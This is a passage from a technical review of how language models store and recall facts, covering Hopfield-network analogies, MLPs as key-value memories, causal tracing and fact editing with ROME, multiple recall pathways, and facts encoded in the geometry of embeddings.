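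Finally, a Hopfield network returns the pattern it completes, while attention matches a key and returns a value, which can contain something else, much as the matrix memory took a cue for Merkel and returned "German". In the derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues, each value is still a transformed key. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC1-Hard Problems* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that transformers drop this restriction and learn a separate matrix for the values. The output of attention then need not resemble a stored key, so the idea of settling into a memory no longer strictly applies.

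### From attention to the MLP

The MLPs, where many researchers expect to find a model's facts, have a similar form. Let $k_\mu$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit *μ* and $v_\mu$ its outgoing weights. Leaving out constants, an MLP computes

$$\sum_\mu v_\mu\, f(k_\mu \cdot q)$$

where *f* is the function that suppresses weak signals. In a Hopfield layer, the shares from the softmax would take the place of *f*. Ramsauer and colleagues describe a layer of this kind, in which the stored patterns are learned weights that stay the same for every input, and suggest that it could replace an ordinary layer of a network.

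Treating an existing MLP as such a memory means assuming that the difference between *f* and softmax doesn't matter much. With softmax, the hidden units' shares must add up to one, so a strong match reduces all the others. In an MLP, each hidden unit responds regardless of the rest and the contributions add up, so many weak matches can outweigh a strong one, as they did in the 1982 network.

Krotov and Hopfield found a connection that does not need softmax. Each unit in their network updates by comparing *F* at two nearby points, and the difference is roughly the slope of *F*. The slope of $x^n$ is proportional to $x^{n-1}$. So one update of their network matches an ordinary network with one hidden layer, whose units output a value proportional to $x^{n-1}$ when their input is positive and zero when it is negative. If *n* is 2, this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then the most common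 choice in deep learning.

By this comparison, a standard hidden layer corresponds to the least steep energy in the family, where memories are most easily confused. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. With *n* at 2 or 3, information about each digit was spread over several hidden units, so the weights of a single unit did not look like a digit. They call this the feature-matching mode. With a large *n*, which they call the prototype mode, the weights of a single unit tended to look like a whole digit.

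An MLP that holds one fact per hidden unit would have to work more like the networks with a large *n*. This is a further assumption that the form of the equation doesn't support, though the digit networks don't refute it either. They had to sort images into ten classes, which rewards finding features that many images share, whereas a language model also has to produce arbitrary names and dates.

### A Hopfield store that trains a generative network

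Retrieval and reconstruction can also work together in one system, with a separate network for each. Spens and Burgess (2024) built such a model of human memory in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. A modern Hopfield network represents the hippocampus and stores each image after a single exposure. Spens and Burgess set *β* to 20, which was high enough that the network returned individual images and almost never blends. When they gave it random noise, it settled into one of the stored images.

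They used this to imitate the replay of memories during sleep. After storing 10,000 simple computer-generated scenes in the Hopfield network, they fed it noise 10,000 times and used the scenes that came out to train a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers, here 20, and rebuild the image from them. After training, the autoencoder could restore a damaged scene without the Hopfield network.

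The autoencoder's recall was less faithful. When Spens and Burgess trained one on handwritten digits, the digits it recalled were more typical than the originals, and different examples of the same digit became more alike. It also recalled objects seen from unusually near or far as closer to their usual apparent size, an error people sometimes make when remembering photographs.

In an extended version of the model, the Hopfield network stores the short list of numbers for a new scene, along with any details the autoencoder got wrong when it tried to reproduce the scene, instead of the whole image. Recall rebuilds a typical scene from the numbers and then puts the unexpected details back. This is a working example of the partial reconstruction that Brewer and Nakamura proposed. Storing fewer details saved space but made recall more stereotyped.

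The extended model also reproduced the false memories that Roediger and McDermott found with word lists. Spens and Burgess trained an autoencoder on simple stories, so that it learned which words tend to occur together, and then stored the word lists. At recall, the model often added a related word that was not on the list, because the numbers that generate "bed" and "tired" also tend to generate "sleep". It did so more often for longer lists, as people do.

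The same image can thus pass from one form of memory to the other. The Hopfield network first stores it as a separate trace that could be deleted, and the autoencoder can later produce it from weights that it also uses for thousands of other images. The autoencoder's recall still depends on having learned from the image, but some of the detail comes from what similar images have in common. Spens and Burgess suggest that the original trace could then be dropped, though they did not simulate this.

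How often a network is trained on an item may also affect which form the memory takes. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* treats diffusion models, a type of image generator, as associative memories. It describes how, under the same learning rule, a network may memorise images if training keeps returning to the same few, but learns the general distribution they come from if each image is new. Replay could therefore help to preserve a single experience by presenting it to the network repeatedly.

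Spens and Burgess later replaced the autoencoder with a language model. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion weights, represents the neocortex. The store holds each of 500 short stories as one vector that captures the gist, along with the phrases that the language model predicts least well. To recall a story, the language model regenerates it from the vector and phrases. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the store kept the surprising detail that she took a nap on the way. In the recalled version, her favourite part was the shark tank, a detail that was not in the original.

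To simulate consolidation, they trained the language model on its own reconstructions of the stories, this time from the gist alone. In one story, a woman named Jane arrived late on her first day at work. Before this training, the language model guessed without help from the store that a traffic delay had made her late. Afterwards it correctly answered that she had overslept. Its versions of the stories became more like the originals but kept some distortions, and they became less like them again as it trained on new stories.

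The researchers also repeated Bartlett's experiment with "The War of the Ghosts". The model's version was more distorted after consolidation than before. When they trained copies of the model on articles about politics, health, sport, nature or the universe before giving them the story, each copy added words from its subject to the story.

This later work relies less on the Hopfield networks. After checking that the networks could reproduce the sequences in each task, Spens and Burgess mostly used the sequences directly to save computing time. The results are therefore mainly about the language model. They show that its weights can learn details of particular stories, such as why Jane was late, while its general knowledge fills in much of the rest.

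## The account of factual recall as lookup

Spens and Burgess did not examine how their language model's weights produced a detail such as why Jane was late. A common explanation is that language models look facts up. On this view, part of the network recognises the subject of the question and returns information that training linked to that subject. Researchers have tested this mainly by interfering with a network while it answers and measuring how the answer changes.

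### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started from the form of the MLP, which they wrote as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

This is the same sum over hidden units as in the comparison with Hopfield networks. Each unit's incoming weights are a key (a row of *K*), and its outgoing weights are a value (a row of *V*). Here *f* sets negative matches to zero, so only keys that match the input contribute. These keys and values persist from one run to the next, unlike those in attention.

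To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and her co-authors picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and found the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students recognised at least one pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned a subject, such as television shows. The examples in the paper are topics and turns of phrase, not facts about one person or place.

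A layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries, even though the formula resembles a lookup. A typical passage matched between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's output was not the top-ranked word of any single value. The exceptions often involved common words such as "the" or very short passages, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single keys may "cache" these.

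Researchers still use this reading, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Many researchers turned to them because single hidden units can be hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP's units are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. This makes it more plausible that relatively few units matter for a given answer, though each may also serve many other answers.

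### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a particular fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
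- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen token and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

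*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. An activation that raised it to 0.4 would have an indirect effect of 0.399.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

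Causal tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer, but it does not directly show which weights supplied that information, because a vector in the middle of the network contains what all earlier layers added. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so its effect must depend on the MLPs in the layers above.

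### Rewriting a fact

If an MLP works as a memory, one should be able to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues tried this with a method called ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP like the matrix memories of the 1970s. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first compute a key *k*\*, the average activity of the MLP's hidden units at the end of "Space Needle" in several contexts. They then search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. Finally, they change the matrix *W* to

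$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that are common among those keys.

The small matrix that stored German for Merkel and French for Deneuve shows how this works. Leaving out *C*, changing Merkel's answer to French takes one outer product:

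$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Merkel's cue now gives (1, −1), which is French. Deneuve's answer stays the same because her cue is orthogonal to Merkel's, even though the edit changed every weight in the second row.

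Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in 100% of cases when the prompt used the original wording and in 96.4% when it was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a successor, MEMIT, that can edit up to 10,000 facts.

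One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Neither detail was part of the edit. The model apparently filled them in from its general knowledge of medicine, so even a fact that researchers insert directly can lead to reconstruction. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked to name Seattle's iconic landmark.

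A successful edit does not show that the old fact was stored where the edit was made. ROME adds a single outer product to the existing weight matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this simple form to identify the edited layer. One could therefore subtract the trace of the inserted fact, but the trace that training left of the old fact may be somewhere else.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the two places coincide, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average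 in every tested layer except the last. Editing a fact therefore doesn't require finding it first, and a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how information moves through the network. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the vectors at its tokens cannot depend on the words that follow. The model has to produce the answer, "Apple", at "by".

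Their main method, attention knockout, blocks one position from using information from another by setting the attention between them to zero over several neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. So the last position receives information about the relation first and then about the subject.

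They applied the model's final readout to the subject's vector to see what it contained by then, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers lowered it by less than 30%.

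These results suggest that recall has three stages. Early MLPs add many attributes associated with the subject to the vector at the end of its name, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention then extracts the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, attention in at least one layer added a vector whose top word was the final answer. Just before this, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word.

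The process resembles fetching a whole file on Beats Music and then picking one line from it. Such files seem to contain loose regional associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some facts also come from attention heads rather than MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer.

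Some of the queries may not involve recalling the fact at all. The GPT-2 XL prompts appear to be the set in which Saynova, Hagström and colleagues later found many probable shortcuts.

### Answers that add up

*Dissecting Recall* describes one mechanism that selects the right attribute, but Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several weaker mechanisms add up to the answer. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, using direct logit attribution. Because the final vector is a sum of what each component adds, this method can multiply each addition by the unembedding matrix to show how much it directly adds to each possible answer's score.

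They found attention heads that draw mostly on the subject and promote its attributes, and heads that draw mostly on the relation and promote answers of the right kind. Here is an example with invented scores for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each head alone leaves two candidates tied, but together they give Italy about 79% of the probability among these three words. In the real model, other heads do both jobs at once, and MLPs also promote answers of the right kind.

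Subject heads promote their attribute whether or not it is relevant. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads in this model hardly depend on the subject, and when the researchers replaced the output of the main relation heads with output from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. The model raises the scores of all answers that fit the subject and all answers that fit the relation, and the right answer scores highest because it fits both. A database query, by contrast, returns only the record that matches all its conditions.

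### Inside the lookup table

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried to explain the first step of this process unit by unit. They studied how Pythia-2.8b connects the names of 1,500 athletes with baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name, and five MLPs then produce a vector from which a simple readout can identify the sport. A reduced model with little more than those five MLPs still identified the sport correctly for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

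The researchers could not explain what happens inside the five MLPs. No single layer or small group of units performed the lookup. One hypothesis was that the first few MLPs give each full name a nearly unique code and the later ones look up the sport for that code. In the strict version of this hypothesis, the codes are arbitrary and contain no information about the sport. But a readout could identify the sport increasingly well across the layers that were supposed to do only the coding, which ruled out the strict version.

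The researchers came to suspect there was little more to find, since no rule connects the name Michael Jordan with basketball and training could have fitted such pairs in countless messy ways. They pointed out that any network with a limited set of inputs can be written as a table of inputs and outputs. In that sense these MLPs are a lookup table, but so is any system that gives consistent answers. Calling them a lookup table describes what the layers achieve but doesn't settle whether they retrieve facts or reconstruct them.

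### Several paths to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer a question about it. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly.

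The researchers illustrate the method with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The first step is to find the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. They "lock" the name's vectors by copying them from one layer into all later layers, so that nothing can change them, and check whether the model still answers "German". In this example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the vectors can be locked and the model still gives that answer.

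The second step identifies which earlier layers the model needs. The researchers run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then rerun the Merkel prompt but let only selected layers process her name, each starting from the output of the previous selected layer. The skipped layers receive the activations for Gates. If the model still outputs "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The search begins at the embeddings and always skips as far ahead as it can. In the illustration, going straight to layer 5 produces "English", but going to layer 4 preserves "German", and from there the search can skip to layer 8. The result is what they call a minimal path, a set of layers that fails if any one is missing.

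The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The embeddings count as one step, so about five layers did the processing in Llama and about seven in Qwen. About a third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Processing of the name usually finished early, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

If the vectors at the end of a path held a complete record of the fact, they should be enough for the rest of the model to answer correctly. To test this, the researchers passed those vectors to all later layers and gave every earlier layer the activations for Gates. Llama still answered correctly in about 56% of cases and Qwen in about 44%. In the other cases, the model also needed information from intermediate stages of the path.

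They let the search continue past the normal end point. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, it found a different path that also worked. These alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other produced another working path. There may be many more, because the search did not try every combination.

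Hochman and colleagues say the term "retrieval" is "not well defined" in this research. It could mean a gradual accumulation of information over many layers, or the moment when a vector first contains enough to produce the answer. They call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results may also explain why tracing helped so little with editing. An edit could succeed at any stage the answer must pass through, wherever the knowledge came from.

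The alternative paths work when researchers force the model to use them, but the model may never use them in a normal run, and they could be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received copies of Merkel's own vectors instead of those for Gates, the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later, although all paths kept nearly the same length.

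A path through several layers also doesn't show that each layer stores part of the fact. Some may only combine the pieces of the name or convert the result into a form that later layers can use, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge. A second path doesn't require a second copy of the fact either, since two paths can share layers. Some paths might reach "German" through the sound of the name, because a path counts as successful whenever the right word comes out.

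### Differences between model families

Most of the early work used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests on 17 models from four families. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the end of the subject's name had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention was also very important, often more so than the early MLPs.

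The tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring attention in early layers had a large effect, but freezing the most important attention layer in its corrupted state reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP. Switching early attention off completely, however, sharply reduced the number of relevant words the model produced. There were also exceptions within families, since Llama 3.2-3B depended on early attention in this last test and Llama 3.1-8B depended on early MLPs.

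Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The athlete study suggests another explanation, because in that study early attention combined the parts of a name. If a model does not identify which Michael the prompt is about, it will fail to recall his sport, regardless of where that fact is stored.

### Facts that depend on the year

All these studies treat a fact as having one answer. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts whose answer depends on the year. For example, the answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but it becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and found that the year affects the answer by two routes.

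In the first route, the year changes the vector at the end of the subject's name. When the researchers moved this vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, the score for the 2010 team rose and the score for the 2020 team fell, while the scores for his other teams hardly changed. In the second route, the last position receives information about the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a higher score for one team.

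Niwa and colleagues blocked one route at a time and found that the two contributions roughly add up, and that both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the cases where at least one did. The route through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the effect for relations involving political offices and similar positions, but only 20% to 46% for those involving sports teams.

They therefore describe recall as selecting among competing answers instead of retrieving a single stored one. The prompts always put the year before the name, which the first route requires. Even so, the information a model assembles about Ronaldo depends on the earlier words of the question, rather than being a fixed file that it loads whenever his name appears.

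### Which tests lookup passes

Factual recall in these models passes the persistence test, at least if the lasting state can be spread over many weights. For arbitrary facts, such as an athlete's sport, it probably also passes the tests of causal dependence and origin. It passes the separability test only in part.

The enriched vector at the end of a name most resembles a record, but it consists of temporary activations, so the lasting state must be in the weights that produce it. None of these experiments found a set of weights that holds only one fact.

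The evidence that facts are separable comes mainly from editing. Researchers can change one answer without changing most similar ones, which would be difficult if all facts about a subject or relation were inseparable. However, ROME adds a new trace without removing the old one. If a model can reach a fact by several paths, removing it may require changes in several places.

Causal dependence on having learned the fact is harder to establish, because switching off a layer shows only that the answer depends on that layer. A direct test would compare models trained with and without the fact. The athletes' names give little clue to their sports, so the model must have learned the connection, but it may not have needed to learn a person's mother tongue if the name sounds German.

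A model's answer can draw on both general knowledge and what the model learned about the specific subject. Relation heads contribute general knowledge, in the form of a list of countries that is the same for every landmark. To single out Italy, the model must use something it learned about the Colosseum. When a model adds details beyond the fact itself, as in the story of Pierre Curie's vaccine, those details can come from general knowledge.

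## Facts held in the arrangement of embeddings

On the lookup account, weight matrices hold the facts and embeddings are simply labels. The numbers that stand for Angela Merkel only need to differ enough from those for Catherine Deneuve. But training also adjusts the embeddings, and could place them so that their positions hold the facts, as a map shows which towns are neighbours without listing the pairs. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call storage in a matrix "associative memory" and storage in positions "geometric memory".

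### Six villages around a lake

Suppose a network has to learn which of six villages on a road around a lake are next to each other, and it sees only neighbouring pairs. The villages and their links form a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Let Φ(*u*) be the embedding of village *u*. In associative memory, the score for answering *v* when asked about *u* is

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\, \Phi(b)^\top$$

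where the sum runs over the learned pairs, as in the matrix memories of the 1970s. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have length one, neighbours score 1 and all other pairs score 0.

Geometric memory in its simplest form has no matrix:

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

If the six villages are placed at the corners of a regular hexagon, one unit from its centre, the score for two villages is the cosine of the angle between them.

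| Steps apart along the road | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |

In the hexagon, the village on the opposite shore is farther away than the one two steps along, although the network was trained on neither pair. The matrix gives both pairs the same score. But with the hexagon, each village scores highest with itself, so the network needs another mechanism to avoid answering with the village in the question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that trained networks usually avoid this mistake.

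### Finding a path from its links

To test for geometric memory, researchers used a "path-star" graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run from one central node. In some training examples, the network received a node and had to output a neighbour, and together these examples covered every link. In others, it received the last node of a path and had to output the whole route from the centre. The researchers kept some paths out of this second group, so the network saw every link in those paths but never the whole path.

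The hardest step is the first one away from the centre. Each later node is just the next one along the path, but to choose the first node the network has to identify which path ends at the given node. The researchers therefore also trained networks to produce only that first node. After training on 75% of the paths, transformers chose the right first node for unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

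With an associative memory, the network would have to start at the last node and look up each preceding node in turn until it reached the centre, in a single run and without writing out the intermediate nodes. Some paths were ten steps long. Training would have to find the whole chain of lookups at once, because a chain with one wrong step scores as badly as one with every step wrong. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with path length.

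Two failures support this argument. Transformers fail even on tiny path-star graphs when the links are in the prompt instead of the weights. They also failed at the task with memorised links when the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, which left only lookup available. But nobody has proved that this task is hard to learn by lookup.

The networks may have succeeded because training gave the first and last nodes of a path more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths. A network could then choose the first node with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The same arrangement appeared when the researchers trained a network on only single links, even though no training example contained both ends of a path. After further training on the first-node task, such a network also did well on unseen paths.

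### Why the arrangement is puzzling

A network can memorise every link without arranging its embeddings in this way, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for something that might force it to. Training on finding paths is not necessary, because the arrangement also appears in networks trained only on links. The arrangement does not result from a lack of room for a lookup table either, because on small graphs the same networks could memorise all the links with frozen embeddings.

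Training also finds lookup more easily than geometric storage. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network formed an associative memory, which stores facts for lookup, in two training steps, while the geometric one took about 100. A preference for compact solutions does not readily explain geometric storage either. For graphs with few links per node, the researchers calculate that associative storage is at most twice as complex as geometric storage, and sometimes no more complex.

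They found a partial answer in a much simpler network that has only an embedding table, which it uses for both input and output, and therefore can't store links in a separate matrix. Let *A* be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. It can be written as a sum of patterns $e_i$, called eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_i$:

$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e_i e_i^\top \qquad A^\ell = \sum_i \lambda_i^\ell\, e_i e_i^\top$$

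Each entry of $A^\ell$ counts the routes of *ℓ* steps between two nodes. As *ℓ* grows, the strongest patterns in $A^\ell$ dominate, so they describe how the graph is connected over long distances. The simple network's embeddings came to consist of only a few of the top patterns, even when they were large enough to hold all of them. For the six villages, the top two patterns, apart from one that has the same value at every village, are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the hexagon.

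This explains how training on single links can produce information about distant nodes, but not why a deeper network, which could use lookup instead, ends up with a similar arrangement. The transformers' embeddings were less orderly than the simple network's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

### Memorising without a map

Other networks memorise links without forming a visible map of the graph. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers on several kinds of graph until their accuracy exceeded 99.9%. They then used a rank correlation to measure whether nodes closer in the graph also had closer vectors, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

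In graphs of 60 nodes, the correlation was 0.04 for both chains and closed loops, 0.33 for graphs in which every node had three links, and 0.63 for irregular graphs that combined local links with random shortcuts. Reddy and colleagues attribute these differences to how interchangeable the nodes are. If many nodes play the same role in the task, training can give them arbitrary codes.

Their measure may understate the geometry. The links in the loop ran in one direction, so the node just behind another counted as 59 steps away. A perfect ring would place these two nodes side by side, so it could score close to zero. But a chain does not have this problem, and they found the same overall pattern with links in both directions. The measure could also miss a zigzag arrangement that Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes saw, in which neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close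 together. Even so, the results suggest that a network can memorise links perfectly without its embeddings forming a usable map.

### Vectors that contain their own answers

The villages have only one relation, but a person has several, such as native language, birthplace and occupation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how one embedding can hold them all. In their account, a subject's vector is the sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP selects the queried attribute.

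They prove that this can work by constructing such a network. Suppose the code for German is (1, −1) and the code for Hamburg, where Merkel was born, is (−1, −1). Her embedding has one block of numbers for her language and another for her birthplace:

$$(1, -1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, -1, -1) = (1, -1, -1, -1)$$

The MLP then replaces each number *z* with

$$\max(0,\, z - p) - \max(0,\, -z - p)$$

where the penalty *p* is 0 for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for the others. With *p* = 0 the formula returns *z*, and with *p* = 2 it returns 0, because *z* is always 1 or −1. A question about Merkel's language therefore leaves only (1, −1), which is German. The MLP needs no information about Merkel to do this. It only has to know which block belongs to which relation.

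Real codes have to be longer so that the network can tell many answers apart. For *N* subjects, *N* possible answers and *R* relations, the construction uses embeddings of length

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this comes to 1,153 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts and found that 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall, while networks with frozen random embeddings needed 512. The required length grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained. When they were frozen, it grew much faster, as a power of the number of subjects.

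The logarithm describes only the length of each vector. Every subject still needs its own vector, and Ravfogel and colleagues say the total number of weights is similar to that of a lookup memory. The facts were random, so they could not be compressed, and the network has to store about 690,000 bits for the 65,536 facts in the example. With embeddings of length 128, the input embedding table contains 524,288 numbers, four times as many as the MLP. The information has moved from the MLP to this table, where the network finds it by the subject's row number.

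### New facts for a frozen MLP

If this account is right, the trained MLP should also work for facts it has never processed. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that takes a subject's embedding to the vector of its attribute.
2. They gave every subject new, randomly chosen attributes.
3. They calculated new subject embeddings from which the same maps would produce the new attributes.
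4. They put these embeddings into the network and left everything else unchanged, including the MLP.

Without further training, the network answered many questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that had stored the old subject-answer pairs would not have helped. When the researchers repeated the procedure on networks trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance, as expected if those networks stored the facts in their other weights.

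The researchers wrote the answers into the embeddings, so the networks did not learn the new facts by themselves. The experiment shows that the facts were in the embeddings and that the MLP had learned a general way of selecting them. In a related test, changing one attribute in a subject's vector changed the answer for that relation and mostly left the subject's other answers unchanged.

The attributes interfere with one another if the embedding vectors are too short. With vectors of length 48, a network answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the same subject, like answering with Merkel's birthplace when asked for her native language.

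### Linear decoding in pretrained models

Linear maps can also read facts from the vectors of real language models. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced most of a model's processing after the subject's name with a single formula for each relation *r*:

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the vector at the end of the subject's name in an intermediate layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model produces its answer. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same matrix and bias vector should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and the tuba player Carol Jantsch to "tuba". The researchers estimated each relation's map from eight examples. In 48% of the 47 relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The maps did poorly for some other relations, such as the chief executive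 of a company, even when the full model answered correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on five newer models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. They also tested three of these models on facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew. At the best layer, the maps picked the right answer out of the whole vocabulary for 53% to 55% of subjects they had not been trained on. Always giving the most common answer would have been right for 14% to 18%. The maps were right about 85% of the time for languages spoken but only 30% to 40% for places of birth, perhaps partly because languages are easier to guess.

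Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that linear maps for decoding relations are less specific than they seem. One relation's map often worked on the subjects of another relation if the two shared a property. For example, a map for the country of a capital city extracts much the same property as a map for the country of a dish. They also compressed 47 maps, with about 788 million numbers in total, into a system with fewer than one million that was more accurate than the original maps. A map that turns "sushi" into "Japan" may therefore be picking up a general association with Japan rather than a separate record of where sushi comes from.

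The quality of linear decoding is also strongly correlated with how often the subject and object appear together in the training data (Merullo et al., 2025, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*). Facts about obscure people may therefore fit this account less well than facts about famous ones.

### From one-layer networks to language models

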